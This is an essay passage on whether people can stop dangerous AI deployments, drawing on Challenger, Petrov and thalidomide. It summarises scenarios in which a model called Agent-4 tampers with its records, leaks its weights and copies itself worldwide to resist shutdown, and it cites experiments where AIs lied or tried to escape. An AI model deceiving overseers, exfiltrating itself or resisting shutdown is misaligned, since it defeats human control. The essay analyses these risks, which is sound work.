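Like the Thiokol engineers, the safety researchers can only advise, and they have worrying evidence that falls short of proof. But the leak lets them make their case again to a different audience. Thiokol's engineers had one evening to make theirs, and the most senior officials never heard them.

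### A shutdown order that comes too late

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a scenario written with help from Kokotajlo's team, starts from a similar position but assumes Agent-4 would resist. After the leak, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model to test each other. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House nevertheless decides it cannot keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", meaning its goals probably differ from those its developers intended, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy.

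In this scenario, people notice the danger, object and get Agent-4 halted, but the halt doesn't contain it. Agent-4, which helps to run OpenBrain's security, has already let Chinese hackers steal its weights. China also freezes its copies, but only after Agent-4 has sent itself to computers around the world. Agent-4 later publishes its weights, and more than a dozen governments start using it.

Kelsey's refusal had a milder form of this weakness, since Merrell had already given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors. Those pills would eventually run out, but anyone with enough computing power can keep copying a model.

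Both scenarios are fiction by people who take the danger very seriously, so they can't show how often a committee or a president would order a halt. They are more useful for showing what else has to happen for the order to have any effect.

### The case for expecting a stop

The hopeful view is more convincing if it doesn't depend on one person. To build its largest models, a company needs many employees, a huge supply of chips and a government's tolerance, and it could lose any of these. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the general point that even dictators rely on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, to keep their power. OpenAI's employees used their company's reliance on them in 2023, though to bring Altman back rather than to stop a deployment.

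Some institutions also have vetoes, as the US Commerce Department showed in June 2026. Objectors may have better evidence than Boisjoly, who had photographs from one very cold flight that he could not repeat. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, change one condition and record everything it does. They usually have more time to think than the few minutes Petrov had, and unlike a Soviet officer, they can go to the press.

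*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds an argument from self-interest, using game theory to examine when a state would gain from a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The answer depends mainly on how much the state would lose if it lost control of the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being first is worth 10 to a state but carries a one-in-five chance of losing control. If the resulting loss would be 20, going ahead is worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. If the loss would be 100, going ahead is worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10, and even a selfish government would prefer that nobody build the AI.

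That would be a more reliable reason to stop than anyone's courage. But governments act on the harm they expect, which may be much smaller than the real harm. And if a government expects its rival to build the AI anyway, it can't escape the danger by holding back, so each needs some assurance that the other will hold back too.

*Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, an alternative timeline by a little-known blogger, contains the plainest prediction of a stop. It predicts that "at least one event during the course of race to Superintelligence" will wake governments up, after which the technology "gets heavily regulated and almost banned".

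### Warning shots

Many people use the term *warning shot* for an AI accident or near miss that is serious enough to convince people of the danger but leaves them able to act.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on a warning shot in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They recall that around 2010, people said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in experiments, and the response has been "a collective shrug". People could dismiss each incident by saying, for example, that the test was contrived or the model was playing a role.

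Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI clumsy enough to cause a survivable disaster is not the kind they fear most, so people may draw the wrong lesson from the disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say they urgently needed a more powerful AI to defend against the next one. The two also point to Covid-19. Governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though the virus might have escaped from a laboratory.

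In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025), Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines a warning shot in which an AI kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. She changed careers within months of seeing ChatGPT, which worked as a warning for her because she had a background in linguistics and had thought a lot about whether a machine could talk like that.

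The 2026 scenario also includes deaths in intensive care, but the developer finds the cause in the model's records and withdraws the model at once, and Congress passes a law. The difference is largely whether a company looks for the cause and shares what it finds.

The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment under Elmore's essay, makes the more basic objection that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If nothing terrible happened, one person sees a narrow escape and another sees a minor bug that someone has fixed. Dillon and Tinsley's participants tended towards the second view, taking more risks after they read about near misses.

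The arguments show that people can't count on a warning shot, but one could still help. Another commenter, Stefan Torges, points out that political scientists have found some support for the idea that policy changes in bursts after a shock. ChatGPT prompted a burst of policymaking, although he notes that little of it lasted. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a more recent test. OpenAI did pause in response, but it was training large models again within weeks.

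### No single decision, and others to take it

An AI company may never face one clear decision like the Challenger launch, which had a countdown, or Kelsey's review, which had a sixty-day deadline. When the committee votes in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 already handles the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily work, and the scenario describes no vote on giving it those jobs. A person with a veto over releases might have nothing to veto until the company already depended on the model.

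An employee who refuses to take part may also be easy to replace. When McDonald would not sign the launch recommendation, Kilminster signed it. Competition makes whole organisations replaceable in the same way, and it also changes what the people inside them are willing to risk.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the effect of a rival by having participants play in pairs. In each round, they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. Participants who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the risk rose with how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

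Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was higher, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. They seemed to respond to the other player instead, choosing the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. These last results came from exploratory analyses of 338 participants, so they need repeating. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company could harm everyone.

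If the pattern holds, telling a trailing company that its next model is more dangerous may change little. The players who were ahead tended to take fewer risks, which is some comfort. But in the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders treat their lead as a reason to continue, asking the President "Why stop when we are winning?" when a frightened China offers a treaty.

Then there is the difficulty that defeated Boisjoly, who could not put a number on the danger. Suppose that one advanced model in ten is secretly dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 30% of the harmless ones. (The numbers are invented.) A flagged model then has a 25% chance of being dangerous:

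0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

Most people would refuse to board an aircraft with those odds. But in the second scenario, the model would pass the White House's test because it is still more likely than not to be safe. With evidence like this, the outcome depends mostly on who has the burden of proof.

### Automating the people who could refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for many people's cooperation, which the hopeful argument relied on. A leader who can replace soldiers and officials with AI doesn't have to persuade them. They fear that a small group, or even one person, could seize power using AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to do this.

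Suppose a seizure of power needs twenty officials, any of whom could block it, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If twenty copies of one AI model do the same jobs and all decide alike, the chance falls to 10%. If the leader has trained the model to be loyal, it may be close to zero. Real copies would see different information and might not always agree, but Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a group of copies to be much more uniform than any human organisation.

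The same uniformity could help if developers trained AI systems to refuse, as Patel wants. If a model reliably refused to help with a coup, every copy of it would refuse. But whoever decides what the model should refuse could be planning the coup.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses Petrov's case to raise a similar worry about war. As armed forces automate early warning and response, people may lose the chance to question what the machine reports. The review also cites studies in which AI systems recommended more aggressive actions than human strategists did, including nuclear escalation in simulated conflicts. The models in those studies are now old, and better ones may be more cautious. Automated systems could also keep some safeguards. In 1983 the Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating probably mattered more than Petrov did, and a government could build a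 similar rule into an automated system.

### Stories told to encourage people

People who tell Petrov's story could answer that they tell it to encourage others to act as he did, not to estimate how often people do. *Petrov Day Retrospective, 2023* (2023) describes the central theme of most Petrov Day celebrations as a wish to "be the sort of people who don't destroy the world".

This is a good answer as long as nobody also uses the stories as reassurance. It does raise the question of which conduct to encourage. In LessWrong's 2023 poll on the day's most important virtue, 252 people had voted when the results were written up:

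| Virtue | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Avoiding actions that make the destruction of civilisation noticeably more likely | 57% |
| Resisting social pressure | 22% |
| Accurately reporting what one believes | 11% |
| Quickly orienting to a new situation | 10% |

The organisers had spent less than ten minutes on the options, so the percentages mean little. In the comments, one user explained that they voted for accurate reporting because this is what Petrov did, and argued that people are wrong to remember him mainly for defying the chain of command. The evidence about that night supports this view. Honest reporting is also the virtue that most AI employees could practise, since few of them have a veto.

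The choice matters because people can also imitate Petrov badly. He dismissed an alarm, and an AI manager who decides that a worrying test result must be a fault in the test is doing something similar. The manager might feel brave for resisting the pressure to delay.

The organisers then sent 181 of the voters a second message with a link that would make the recipient's favourite virtue the focus of the next year's event, whatever the majority wanted. Thirty-one (17%) clicked it. Some thought it was a game or clicked before reading, so the result is poor evidence about their characters, but it fits the retrospective's remark that the biggest moral dilemmas often don't come clearly labelled.

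Encouragement may not have much effect either. In Palermo, hearing that others had refused made little difference to whether students refused. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that raising an alarm may lead people to conclude that things will be fine "without my having to personally step in to help". A story about a rescuer could have the same effect on the only person in a position to object.

Stories of defeat carry the opposite risk. Employees who stay silent often expect that speaking up will bring trouble and change nothing, and hearing about Challenger repeatedly could reinforce that expectation. The full story of the evening before the launch is less hopeless. The engineers persuaded their company at first, and anyone on the call with NASA could have spoken up when it resumed. Employees who know this have learned something they can do in a similar situation, which is more useful than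 admiring or pitying Boisjoly.

### The four conditions compared

**Noticing the danger** is probably easier than in the historical cases when a model misbehaves crudely, because people can search its records and repeat the test. It is probably harder when the model can deceive them, since it may behave better when watched, unlike an O-ring. Kokotajlo and colleagues have OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4 in their scenario, but think it very plausible that nobody would.

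People might be unsure what caused even an obvious attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior US security officials facing a huge cyberattack. They learned only in the second round that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Their preferred responses differed widely depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and were often incompatible.

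**Objecting** looks easier. Staff have some legal protection, reporters want to hear from them, and hundreds of OpenAI employees have already signed a petition. Secrecy could reduce this advantage. In *AI 2027*, only about ten safety researchers work on the secret project. If each had a 50% chance of objecting, roughly the rate in workplace surveys, the chance of all ten staying silent would be about one in a thousand. But this estimate assumes that they decide independently, which colleagues rarely do, and that they are still doing the work themselves.

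**Prevailing** looks harder for someone objecting to an AI deployment than it was for Kelsey, who did not have the burden of proof. Thiokol is a better comparison because it was under pressure from an impatient customer. The pressure on AI companies comes from rivals, and it would not end after a short wait, as Thiokol's could have once the weather improved. However, companies and the US government ordered several halts in 2026, so objectors asking for one would have precedents. The evidence on this condition is mixed, and it could change quickly if governments gained clearer powers.

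**Keeping the deployment halted** looks much harder. NASA could have grounded the shuttle without worrying that somebody else would launch it, but if an AI company's deployment is halted, a competitor could deploy another model, or thieves could deploy a stolen copy of the original. Participants in the exercises that Smith and colleagues ran wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, but they thought the United States had neither developed one nor built the means to carry it out.

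Agreements between rivals could help, but they have done badly in simulation games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most powerful AI jointly. When one did, the organisers could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one important party cheated. Companies racing for the most powerful AI often left safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. These findings are the recollections of three organisers, and the rules rewarded players for getting there first, so real governments might behave better. But the organisers also made cheating harder when players had put more effort into checking on one another.

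Kokotajlo's team now recommends an agreement that relies on such checks. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team wants the United States and China to accept a "verified slowdown" as part of a deal between the major powers. In its new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the two countries ban runaway AI development, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of cautious safety work. The ban holds because each country can check that the other is complying.
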